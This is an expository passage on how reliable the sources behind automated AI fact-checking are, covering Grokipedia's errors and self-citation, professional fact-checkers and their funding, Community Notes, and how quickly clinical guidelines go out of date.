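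Only seven of the 32 errors looked like pure inventions. Poor sources can also cause errors. In *Grokipedia*, a review of the site's first version, Sanger traced several mistakes he had found to bad sources that Grok had treated as reliable. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs for the death of the singer Feist's father. The ranking didn't mention his death, and he was alive that year.

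These cases don't show how often the site is wrong, since people tend to write about entries that annoyed them. Adair also thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and he notes that his Wikipedia article contains no criticism of his work. Competition may have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which people edited an article more after a Grokipedia counterpart appeared.

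### Chatbots that cite it

On 24 January 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. Ammon News' reprint, *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, lists questions about the salaries of Iran's Basij militia, the ownership of the Mostazafan Foundation (an Iranian conglomerate), and the life of the historian Richard Evans. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* adds one about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company. Few readers could spot an error on most of these subjects.

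The Guardian chose the questions, so its count is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia in ordinary use. A citation also doesn't show that the cited claim was false. Still, the Guardian was testing a leading model with web search, which is also what OpenAI uses to grade factual claims. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reported that Grokipedia's content was also appearing in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

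*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports that Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data, counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI products in March 2026, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or about 70 times as many.

Grokipedia's reach may have shrunk since then. The blog of the marketing firm Stan Ventures reported in April that the site ranked in Google's top three for 7,103 search terms, down from a peak of 25,172, and that it had disappeared from ChatGPT's answers. This evidence is weak and predates the site's return in September.

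### How one claim becomes two sources

Checkers often treat agreement between websites as confirmation. This goes wrong when one website got the claim from the other, which can happen in four steps:

1. Grok writes an entry that contains a false claim, for example about who owns an Iranian foundation.
2. Somebody asks another company's chatbot about the foundation. The chatbot searches the web, finds the entry and repeats the claim.
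3. That person puts the answer in a blog post.
4. A third model makes the same claim. A checker searches for evidence, finds both the entry and the blog post, and marks the claim as supported.

The blog post adds no evidence, because its author would have written the same thing whether the claim was true or false. OpenAI's rule for SimpleQA, which requires sources from two different domains, would still have accepted the pair.

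The Guardian's test shows that chatbots use Grokipedia as a source, and people publish what chatbots tell them. A claim's full path from Grokipedia through a chatbot to a published page is much harder to document, because a blogger who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not mention where it came from.

In a shorter loop, Grokipedia cites Grok's own conversations. Somebody on X, Musk's social network, asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok described what it found as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia's entry on Verhofstadt then cited that conversation for a sentence about a food contamination scandal. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to shared Grok conversations in Grokipedia at launch. They call the pattern "LLM auto-citogenesis". "Citogenesis" is a web comic's word for what happens when the press repeats an unsourced claim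 from Wikipedia and Wikipedia's editors then cite the press as the source. By September 2026 Grokipedia was also citing itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted 269 such citations in 29 of their 1,000 articles, including those on Iran and Israel.

Copying from Wikipedia has the same effect. If Wikipedia had given the wrong year for the Mejia power station, Grokipedia would probably have repeated it, and a checker would have found the same wrong year in two encyclopedias. Following the citations would seldom reveal the copying, because only about one Grokipedia citation in 100,000 points to a Wikimedia site. The notice at the foot of an adapted entry is a better clue, but the Mejia entry didn't have one.

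Checkers are most likely to miss Grok's mistakes on obscure subjects, partly because so few other pages cover them. Suppose a checker reads up to five pages about a claim, and two pages on the web repeat Grok's mistake. If the subject is famous, dozens of reporters and historians have written about it independently, and at most two of the five pages repeat the mistake. If only one other page discusses the subject, the checker reads all three, and the pages that repeat the mistake outnumber the one that could correct it. If that third page doesn't address the claim, nothing the checker reads contradicts the mistake.

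Errors about obscure subjects also last longer. Hadad and colleagues found that early contributors to Grokipedia concentrated on famous or controversial topics such as Musk's companies, Vladimir Putin and climate change. Millions of its minor pages have no recorded visits, according to DiResta and Robertson. Even a reader who notices a false claim may have no published source that contradicts it. Savage got one of his removed only because a government press release happened to reveal the date.

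A developer can stop a checker from retrieving Grokipedia by blocking one web address. That wouldn't block the blog post in step 3, which has a different address and may have a human author's name on it.

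## Professional fact-checkers and their published verdicts

A professional fact-checker picks a public claim, researches it, and publishes an article with a verdict and a list of sources. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), conducted for Duke University's Reporters' Lab, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries. Their archives are attractive as a reference because an automated checker that finds a matching article doesn't have to weigh evidence itself. But the archives contain only claims that somebody had the time, interest and money to check.

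### From a claim to a rating

PolitiFact, the American site that Bill Adair founded in 2007, described its procedure in an application that Bigot (2020) assessed for the profession's standards body. Reporters search speeches, transcripts, campaign brochures, social media and readers' suggestions. They look for claims that are verifiable, significant and likely to spread, and they ask whether a statement seems misleading or sounds wrong.

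The reporter contacts whoever made the claim, reads what other fact-checkers have found, consults experts and tries to get the original documents. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*, PolitiFact encourages its writers to use nonpartisan data, often from agencies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many verdicts therefore depend in turn on reference data that the government maintains.

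The reporter then proposes one of six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire. Once the assigning editor and the reporter agree on a rating, the editor takes it to two more editors. They discuss whether the claim is literally true, whether it can be read another way, what evidence the speaker offered and how PolitiFact has rated similar claims. The three editors then vote, and two votes are enough to decide the rating.

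If PolitiFact finds an error that changes the rating, it puts a correction at the top of the article and links to an archived copy of the old version, which is better than the practice for most references.

Some of PolitiFact's rules suit journalism but cause problems when software reuses the verdicts. For example, PolitiFact rates a statement on what people knew when the speaker made it. In June 2020 it gave a Mostly True to Donald Trump's claim that COVID-19 death rates were down. By January 2021 American deaths were near their peak, and if a chatbot had repeated the claim then, a checker that matched it to the old article would have approved a false statement.

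PolitiFact also puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so a low rating can reflect a lack of evidence as well as evidence against the claim. The difference between False and Pants on Fire is whether the claim is ridiculous, not how accurate it is.

### Who checks the fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) is the standards body for professional fact-checkers. It is part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Florida. Its document *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists 31 criteria on nonpartisanship, sources, funding, methods and corrections. Signatories must check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant. Independent organisations must name every funder that provides 5% or more of their revenue. The IFCN doesn't admit organisations if a state, party or politician controls their editorial work.

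The International Fact-Checking Network's *Application process for the IFCN code of principles* describes how organisations become signatories. An applicant pays $200, and an outside assessor who knows the region's journalism gets $350 to review the application and recommend approval or rejection. Approval needs at least six votes on the IFCN's advisory board. Signatories must reapply every year, and the board can remove one that breaks the code in the meantime. A rejected applicant can appeal, or reapply and get a different assessor. The Poynter article *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* says the IFCN reviewed 226 applications and certified 116 organisations in 2024.

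Bigot's report on PolitiFact illustrates how demanding the review is. To demonstrate its fairness, PolitiFact chose ten of its own fact-checks, five of Democrats and five of Republicans, and Bigot found no unfair treatment. For several other criteria, the assessor looks at a random sample. Bigot asked only that PolitiFact tell readers that some complaints may get no reply. PolitiFact added a sentence saying so and passed.

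Certification is a reasonable check that an organisation publishes its methods, names its sources and corrects its mistakes. But the assessor doesn't research the claims again to see how many verdicts are wrong, so a developer can't use certification to estimate $e$, the reference's error rate. Researchers haven't provided this information either. Gehrke and Heinrich (2026) interviewed 16 assessors and board members for *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* because so little was known about their work.

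The IFCN also has fairly close ties to the fact-checkers it certifies. Most of the board members listed on its application page come from fact-checking organisations, although they don't vote on their own organisations' applications. Poynter owns PolitiFact and runs the IFCN, and the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, used to be PolitiFact's editor-in-chief. I would trust PolitiFact's certificate a little less because of these ties, but not much less, since the IFCN publishes the whole assessment.

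### ClaimReview, a label for software

To use a fact-check, a program has to identify the claim being checked and the verdict. ClaimReview, a tagging format that Google and the Reporters' Lab created in 2015, lets software read both without interpreting the article. The fact-checker adds a few lines of code to the web page, with fields such as `claimReviewed` and `reviewRating`. According to Poynter (2025), more than 250,000 fact-checks have been tagged.

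For ten years Google used the tags to show the claim and the verdict in its search results. In June 2025 it announced that it would stop. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complains in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that Google gave no warning and that the plainer results leave out the conclusion. Google told the IFCN that this was a "minor cleanup" that affected few results and had no impact on traffic. That is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier figures, which Full Fact quotes: about 4 billion appearances a year in 2019, and over 120 million views in the European Union in six months of 2024.

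Google has kept Fact Check Explorer, its separate search tool for fact-checks, according to a June 2025 report from the newsletter Indicator, reprinted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. ClaimReview is an open standard, so other search engines and AI developers can keep reading the tags. But fact-checkers may stop adding them now that the largest search engine no longer displays the result, and an AI checker that relied on the tags would then miss articles that are still online. Adair has urged fact-checkers to keep tagging so that technology companies aren't the only ones with a database of their work.

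ClaimReview tags need filtering because any website can label its own page a fact-check. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) took about 51,000 claims from a public feed of these tags and kept the 43,938 from publishers that the IFCN or the Reporters' Lab recognises. They excluded about one claim in seven because neither organisation recognised its publisher, though the verdicts on those claims aren't necessarily wrong.

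Saju and colleagues also had to convert every organisation's labels to one five-step scale. Changing "pants on fire" to "false" loses little, but changing "half-true" to "partly false/misleading" drops the acknowledgement that part of the claim was true. Someone has to make choices like these before an automated checker can use verdicts from several organisations, and the fact-checkers who issued the verdicts have no say in them.

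### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led preprint, is the largest test of PolitiFact's archive as a reference for AI. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek predicted PolitiFact's ratings for the same sample of more than 6,000 claims spanning 18 years. The models could answer "not enough information" instead of choosing one of the six ratings.

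DeVerna and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, let $P$ be the share of the model's uses of that rating that were right, and $R$ the share of the claims with that rating that the model found. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the six ratings. A perfect model scores 1, and a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

| What the model could use | Effect on macro F1 |
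|---|---|
| Its own memory | Scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Memory plus a reasoning mode | Up 0.06 at best on average, down 0.03 for one Gemini model |
| Web search, GPT-4o | Up 0.50 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | Up 0.35 |
| Web search, Gemini | Down |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o | Up to 0.90 |

The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize about 24,000 PolitiFact articles and stored the summaries in a database. For each claim, the program retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and put them in the prompt. Scores rose by 233% on average. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* argues from this result that models need better evidence more than better reasoning.

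I think that conclusion is too strong, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the program retrieved six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to recognise the matching claim and copy the rating next to it. Similarly, in 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with web search linked to the PolitiFact article whose verdict it was supposed to predict. An earlier test, Quelle and Bovet's *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), avoided this by removing PolitiFact from the search results.

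The experiment shows that looking up verdicts works well when somebody has already checked the claim. This is useful because politicians and chatbots repeat themselves. Real use would be harder, because the test claims had the same wording as those PolitiFact had rated, and a chatbot will word its claims differently. The experiment can't show how a model would do on a claim that nobody has checked.

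Web search also helped more than the paper's "moderate gains" suggests. GPT-4o scored about 0.27 from memory and roughly 0.77 with search, and the curated summaries added only another 0.16. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so Gemini's failure to find useful pages is probably weak evidence about current systems.

### When two organisations check the same claim

If PolitiFact's rating is the answer key, it matters whether another competent organisation would have given the same one. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that PolitiFact and Snopes, an older site known for debunking rumours, gave equivalent ratings to about 70% of the 749 claims both had rated. Most of the remaining differences were between neighbouring ratings or in how each site had framed the claim. After adjusting for these, the researchers found one real conflict.

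In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Chloe Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by politicians. The two rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on middle ratings such as Half True and Mostly False.

The two studies are compatible if the kind of claim matters. A rumour that a celebrity has died is either true or false, but a politician's statistic is often correct and still misleading, in which case the rating depends on how serious the editors consider the missing context.

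So a checker can rely on published verdicts to tell whether a claim is basically true, but not to assign an exact rating. A model that reproduced Snopes' judgement perfectly would have missed PolitiFact's rating on about 30% of the shared claims, and nearly all of those "errors" would have been differences of degree. Merging the six ratings into true and false removes most of these mismatches but requires deciding where Half True belongs. For Half True claims, it would be better to show the user the article.

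### The charge of political bias

Critics usually complain that fact-checkers go looking for Republican falsehoods. In *Selection Bias?* (2011), Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota found that over a year PolitiFact had checked the two parties about equally often, but had rated Republican statements false at about three times the rate of Democratic ones. When Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme in January 2025, he said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased.

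PolitiFact says it tries to pick claims from both parties "without keeping count", and more often checks whoever holds power or repeatedly makes misleading statements. At the IFCN's 2026 conference, Holan said that fact-checkers had been accused of bias even when they made every effort to be fair (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

Ostermeier's figures can't settle this, because Republicans may have said more false things that year. Counting Wikipedia's restricted outlets has the same limitation. Equal counts for the two parties wouldn't prove fairness either. A proper test would draw a random sample of politicians' statements, have people rate them without knowing the speaker, and see which ones the fact-checkers had picked. PolitiFact's refusal to keep count weakens its defence, because a count would at least show whether its choices changed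 when the party in power changed.

DeVerna and colleagues found that when GPT models searched for verdicts, the sources they cited were nearly all credible by the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, but leaned left, even with PolitiFact removed. They measured leaning by who had shared each site's links on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans), and PolitiFact scored about −0.3. This score describes a site's audience, so it doesn't show that the site's verdicts are slanted.

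An uneven selection of claims would skew an automated checker even if every verdict were correct. Suppose each party's politicians make 1,000 false claims, and a fact-checking organisation debunks 200 from the first party and 100 from the second. If a chatbot repeats all 2,000, a checker that relies on those verdicts will catch twice as many of the first party's falsehoods. If a developer uses the verdicts as a factuality reward, the model will also unlearn more of the first party's falsehoods than the second's. Auditors who reviewed the verdicts individually would find no mistakes.

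### Living on Meta's money

Meta used to pay fact-checkers in many countries to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, found that the programme supplied an average of 45.5% of their revenue in 2024. That share fell to 34.3% in 2025, after Meta ended the programme in the United States. TikTok's share fell by more than half, and American foreign aid, which had supported media in poorer countries, stopped.

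By early 2026, revenue had fallen at 45% of the organisations, and 38% had cut full-time staff. About three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and 57% got at least half their income from a single source. The survey probably understates the damage because it excludes organisations that had already closed.

Fewer projects have closed than these answers suggest. Ryan counted more than 30 that stopped in 2025 and 10 that started, and the total is down about 6% from its 2024 peak of 464. Those that stopped include Logically Facts, which closed after losing its Meta and TikTok revenue, and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which the newspaper dropped when Glenn Kessler took a buyout in July 2025. Kessler's old verdicts are still usable as a reference, but nobody is adding new ones.

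For an automated fact-checker, declining coverage of topics matters more than the number of organisations. The share of organisations checking claims fell in a year for every topic in the survey, including from 75% to 56% for climate science and from 60% to 40% for historical claims.

The IFCN's code bars funders from influencing verdicts, and I know of no good evidence that Meta did. Meta did influence which claims got checked, because it paid for work on viral posts and exempted politicians' own posts from the programme. As Meta's funding fell, the share of organisations that mostly check nonpolitical online falsehoods dropped from 31% to 24%, and the share that mostly check politics rose from 11% to 19%. This is roughly the shift one would expect from the loss of funding, though other things also changed that year.

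FactCheck.org, another well-known American site, is funded differently. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the site's money comes overwhelmingly from an endowment at the University of Pennsylvania, and that it refuses contributions from unions, partisan organisations and advocacy groups. Its end-of-year appeal for 2026 sought only $75,000 from the public. Few organisations have a rich university to support them in this way.

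AI companies have not replaced Meta as a funder of fact-checking. Only 2.9% of the organisations in the IFCN's survey, or about four, had signed a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, while 63% let AI companies' crawlers copy their articles. AI developers are getting a free reference from fact-checkers who are struggling to fund it, and this is unlikely to last.

Meta's programme was still running outside the United States in late 2026, but its future looked doubtful. In September Meta announced a test of the programme's replacement, Community Notes, in sixteen Latin American countries. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reported that the company was suggesting its work with fact-checkers there could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked it not to replace fact-checking with Community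 Notes, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). UTS (2025) expected the Australian news agency AAP's fact-checking contract with Meta to expire at the end of 2026.

### Community Notes

Community Notes began on Twitter, now X. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system shows a note publicly, without an editor's approval, only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

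X publishes the algorithm. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. The viewpoint scores $f_u$ and $f_n$ describe where the user and the note stand on the main line of disagreement, which the program works out from past ratings. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. A note normally needs an $i_n$ of about 0.40.

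Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5, the raters are equally generous, and half have a viewpoint score of +1 and half −1. If everyone rates a note 1 (helpful), $i_n$ comes out at 0.5 and the note appears. If one camp rates it 1 and the other 0, the viewpoint term explains the whole pattern, $i_n$ is 0, and the note stays hidden. This is true however many people are in the first camp's favour, as long as the program can tell the camps apart. (The real program also shrinks these numbers when there are few ratings.)

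The rule is a clever defence against capture by one faction, as happened at Croatian Wikipedia. But on claims that divide people, it also prevents a true correction from appearing if one side dislikes it. A checker that treated the absence of a note as a sign of accuracy would then approve the uncorrected post.

The system is also slow. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes on X had never reached the public. Those that did took about two weeks on average that year, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

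Community notes cover few of the claims that professional fact-checkers consider important. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Of these, 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checks did, and that its programme is younger than X's.

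Both can be right, since volunteers may correct many posts that AFP would never choose to check. Mantzarlis isn't disinterested, as he was the IFCN's first director, and one agency's choice of posts is a narrow measure. But it is hard to attribute such a large gap to these limitations alone.

Community Notes also depends on professional fact-checkers, whom it is supposed to replace. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that at least 5% of English-language notes on X linked to a professional fact-check, and 7% of those that raters found helpful. The share was higher for notes on posts that belonged to a wider false narrative, which volunteers are least able to research alone. These figures are minimums because a volunteer can read a fact-check and link only to the original document it cites. If Meta's withdrawal causes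 more fact-checking organisations to close, the notes will probably get worse.

In July 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, while human volunteers continued to rate them. This could help with speed and coverage, which are the system's worst problems. But raters see a short, confidently worded note with a link they may not open. As a reference for an AI checker, such notes have the same weakness as AI-written Wikipedia articles.

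## Clinical guidelines and how they are revised

A clinical guideline has to be right on the day a doctor uses it, so somebody has to keep revising it, unlike PolitiFact's 2020 rating of a claim about death rates, which only had to be right in 2020. Most guidelines come from medical societies or public bodies such as the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Guidelines are attractive references for a checker of medical advice because experts have already read the research and agreed on what follows from it. But new research can make a recommendation out of date years before anyone changes the text.

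### How a panel arrives at a recommendation

The organisation in charge appoints a panel, normally of specialists, patients and experts in research methods. The panel chooses its questions, such as whether a new drug prevents second strokes better than aspirin. Reviewers then carry out a systematic review, in which they search medical databases for every relevant study, discard the unsuitable ones and summarise the rest.

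Next, the panel rates how certain the evidence is, often using a method called GRADE. A guideline on food allergy in children, *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, describes the steps. The starting level depends on the type of study, and randomised trials start at "high". The panel takes off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. Problems include flawed studies, conflicting results, evidence about different patients or treatments, imprecise estimates, and signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. If the trials have serious flaws and their results conflict, the rating drops from high to low. Evidence from non-randomised studies can move up, for example if the effect is very large.

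The rating is partly a forecast of whether new research will change the conclusion. In a *Dutch multidisciplinary guideline on anterior knee pain*, "high" means that a change is very unlikely, and "low" means there is a real chance of one.

The panel then decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment. It weighs benefits against harms and considers patients' preferences, cost, fairness and whether clinics could provide it. A panel can therefore make a strong recommendation on moderate evidence, as another children's allergy guideline, *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests*, points out.

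Most checkers would drop the guideline's ratings for strength of recommendation and certainty of evidence. If a model writes that doctors should offer a drug, and the guideline weakly recommends it on very low-certainty evidence, these checkers would still mark the claim "supported". The claim is also partly a judgement about what is worth doing, so two competent panels can read the same trials and give different advice because one health service has less money.

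In 2008 Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, to set standards for developing clinical guidelines. The Institute's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) explains that doctors and consumer groups doubted the quality of many guidelines. Its committee found no existing standards that covered everything it thought necessary, so it proposed eight. Under these standards, an organisation should publish how it made and paid for a guideline, and funders should have no role in writing it. The panel should include patients, use a systematic review, rate both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation, and explain any differences of opinion about it. Outside reviewers and the public should see a draft, and the panel should record in writing why it did or did not change the text in response.

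Under the last standard, which covers updating, each guideline should give its publication date, the date of its evidence review and a proposed date for the next review. Someone should monitor new research in the meantime, and the panel should revise the guideline if, for example, a recommended treatment turns out to cause serious harm. A checker could use these dates to avoid relying on a guideline that is past its review date. However, the standards are only advice, and *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* argues that they need reassessment because medicine has changed since 2011.

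### How quickly recommendations expire

The usual advice to review guidelines every three years comes from Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*. They looked at 17 guidelines from this US government agency, surveyed the original panel members and searched for newer evidence. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and they reached no conclusion on the last. In its summary (AHRQ, 2002), the agency classed the seven as obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on depression, heart failure and unstable angina.

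Shekelle and colleagues estimated that 10% of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years. These estimates are rough because the study covered only 17 guidelines. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.6-year figure runs from 2.6 to 4.6 years, so three years is a sensible review interval but not a particularly cautious one.

Individual recommendations expire sooner. Researchers in Spain rechecked 113 recommendations from four national guidelines and counted each as expired from the date of the first new study that could justify changing it. The share still valid was 92.0% after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The experts often disagreed about which studies were important enough to count, so a different group might have arrived at different percentages.

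The two results are compatible because Shekelle and colleagues judged whole guidelines, which can remain good advice overall after a few details lapse, while the Spanish study judged individual recommendations. The Spanish guidelines averaged about 62 recommendations each, so if 8% expire in the first year, nearly every guideline should contain an outdated one within a year. A checker compares individual claims, so the Spanish figures are more relevant to it.

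A curve like this can be turned into a review date. Let $S(t)$ be the share of recommendations still valid $t$ years after the literature search. If the organisation will tolerate a share $a$ of expired recommendations, it should have a revision ready when

$$S(t) = 1 - a$$

Suppose it will tolerate 10%. The Spanish curve passes 90% between the first and second years, and a straight line between those two points gives

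$$t = 1 + \frac{92.0 - 90.0}{92.0 - 85.7} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

or about 16 months. Tolerating 20% instead gives about 3.4 years. In both cases the clock starts at the literature search. If the panel needs a year to get from the search to publication, a guideline with a 10% limit has only four months left on the day it comes out, and the search for the next edition should already have started.

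For a checker, the average share of expired recommendations over the whole cycle also matters. If the organisation replaces the guideline every $T$ years, that average is

$$\bar{e} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,dt$$

Joining the Spanish points with straight lines, and ignoring the delay before publication, gives these figures:

| Time between revisions | Expired just before revision | Expired on average |
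|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 4% |
| 2 years | 14% | 8% |
| 3 years | 19% | 11% |
| 4 years | 22% | 13% |

If a checker's reference were wrong on 11% of claims and the model were right 98% of the time, about 86% of the checker's flags would be false alarms. That is a worst case, because an expired recommendation rarely points the wrong way. New studies changed the direction of only one of the 113 Spanish recommendations, on drugs for depression. Most of the important new studies changed the quality of the evidence. If only 1% of the recommendations pointed the wrong way, about a third of the flags would be false alarms. A checker that tests only whether a treatment works can use an older guideline than one that tests doses and eligibility.

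Many guidelines go without an update far past any of these dates. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, excluded guidelines most often because they had not been updated in ten years.

### Living guidelines

Some organisations now revise individual recommendations as evidence arrives instead of waiting to replace the whole document. NICE ran all its COVID-19 guidelines this way from March 2020. Its staff searched for new evidence every week and checked ongoing trials every month. NICE could revise a recommendation in response to a relevant new study, a change in policy or law, the withdrawal of a drug or a safety warning about one, or data showing that the disease had changed.

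*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations until August 2022. Their median life was 739 days, or about two years, compared with five years for ordinary NICE guidelines in an earlier study. Recommendations on drugs had a median life of 335 days. NICE published updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them, which is very fast for this field. All the researchers worked for NICE, but the dates are easy to check.

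The median of 739 days is harder to interpret because it partly reflects when NICE withdrew its pandemic rules. Many recommendations on how to organise services were withdrawn, and the researchers counted a withdrawal as the end of a recommendation's life. In addition, 91% of the recommendations were based on the committee's consensus, with no studies cited. These lasted longer than the ones based on quantitative evidence, which had a median life of 321 days. This doesn't show that opinion is more reliable than trials, because a recommendation that nobody is testing can stay in place for a long time whether or not it is right.

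The Stroke Foundation in Australia adopted the method for the more than 300 recommendations in its guidelines, and searches for new research monthly. Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, surveyed the people who write and use the guidelines. Of the users who answered, 69% said they trusted the living version more than the old one. But only 178 of the 18,240 people on the mailing list answered any questions, and they were probably keener than the rest. The number of people using the website roughly tripled between 2016 and 2020, but page views had already quadrupled when a new edition came out in September 2017, before the living pilot began. Neither this evaluation nor NICE's measured whether patients did better.

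Over half of the Australian guideline writers who answered said the new method had increased their workload, and some worried about who would keep paying for it. The Spanish check of four guidelines for expired recommendations took 43 people about 1,170 hours, not counting any rewriting. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension* explains that its panel wanted a living guideline but lacked sustained funding for the software, information specialists and analysts.

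AI could cut these costs. *GUIDE* (2026) presents a system in which language models help a panel update a guideline while experts keep control of the decisions, because the models are still unreliable at quantitative reasoning and at drawing unstated conclusions. This use is promising because so much of the work is screening papers. It carries the same risk of shared mistakes as AI-written Wikipedia articles, but here the mistakes would appear under a medical society's name.

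### Panel members' financial interests

The doctors who know most about a drug have often taken money from its manufacturer. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that, across 37 studies of 14,764 guideline authors, 45% had at least one conflict of interest. The share in individual studies ranged from 6% to 100%. In the ten studies that also checked for undisclosed payments, 32% of authors had received them.

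Under the Institute of Medicine's standards, panel members should sell investments in affected companies and stay off their advisory boards. People with conflicts should never chair a panel and should make up only a minority of it. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), whose guidelines are the most widely used in cancer medicine, is less strict. According to *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest*, the NCCN has since 2015 allowed panel members to receive up to $20,000 a year from any one company and $50,000 in total. Consulting and speaking fees count towards the limit, but research funding and free meals don't, so a member can receive well over $50,000 and still comply. Insurers use these guidelines to decide which treatments to pay for, which gives companies a strong interest in what the guidelines recommend.

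*The Elephant in the Operating Room* cites an association between financial conflicts of interest and what guidelines recommend, and says the effect of the usual safeguards is unknown. The association doesn't show that payments changed anybody's mind, because a company will naturally hire doctors who already like its drug. It is still a reason to look for a second guideline from a panel with fewer financial ties. Unlike the finances of Wikipedia's anonymous editors, these ties are fairly easy to investigate in the United States, where a public database has listed manufacturers' payments to doctors since 2014.

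### When guidelines contradict each other

Two guidelines may disagree. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes this for ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome), a long-term illness in which exertion can make patients worse. NICE once recommended graded exercise therapy, which steadily increases activity, and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment. Its current guideline rejects graded exercise and no longer accepts CBT as a primary treatment. IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates medical treatments, appraised data from the same trial differently and reported a short-term benefit from CBT.

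If a model claims that CBT helps ME/CFS patients in the short term, a checker would probably find support in the German report and in NICE's old guideline, but not in NICE's current one. The two institutes disagree about how to read the evidence, so the checker should rate the claim as contested rather than rely on the newest document.

For twenty years, American doctors could find disagreements like this one for free on the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a US government website that opened in 1998 and held nearly 2,700 guidelines by 2011. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality ran it with a contractor, the ECRI Institute. According to MDedge's *AHRQ National Guideline Clearinghouse shutting down* (2018), the site offered a summary of each guideline, side-by-side comparisons, and articles explaining where guidelines on the same subject agreed and differed. Healthcare Dive reported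 that it had about 200,000 visitors a month.

The site closed on 16 July 2018 because its federal funding ended, according to the agency's notice, quoted in AAFP's *AHRQ* (2018). Monegain's *HHS eliminates 20 years of evidence-based medical guidelines* (2018) cites another notice that said it was unclear when or if anything like the site would return. No one had accused the Clearinghouse of being wrong. The medical societies that wrote the guidelines still had them, but doctors lost the common index and the comparisons, which no single society had much reason to pay for.

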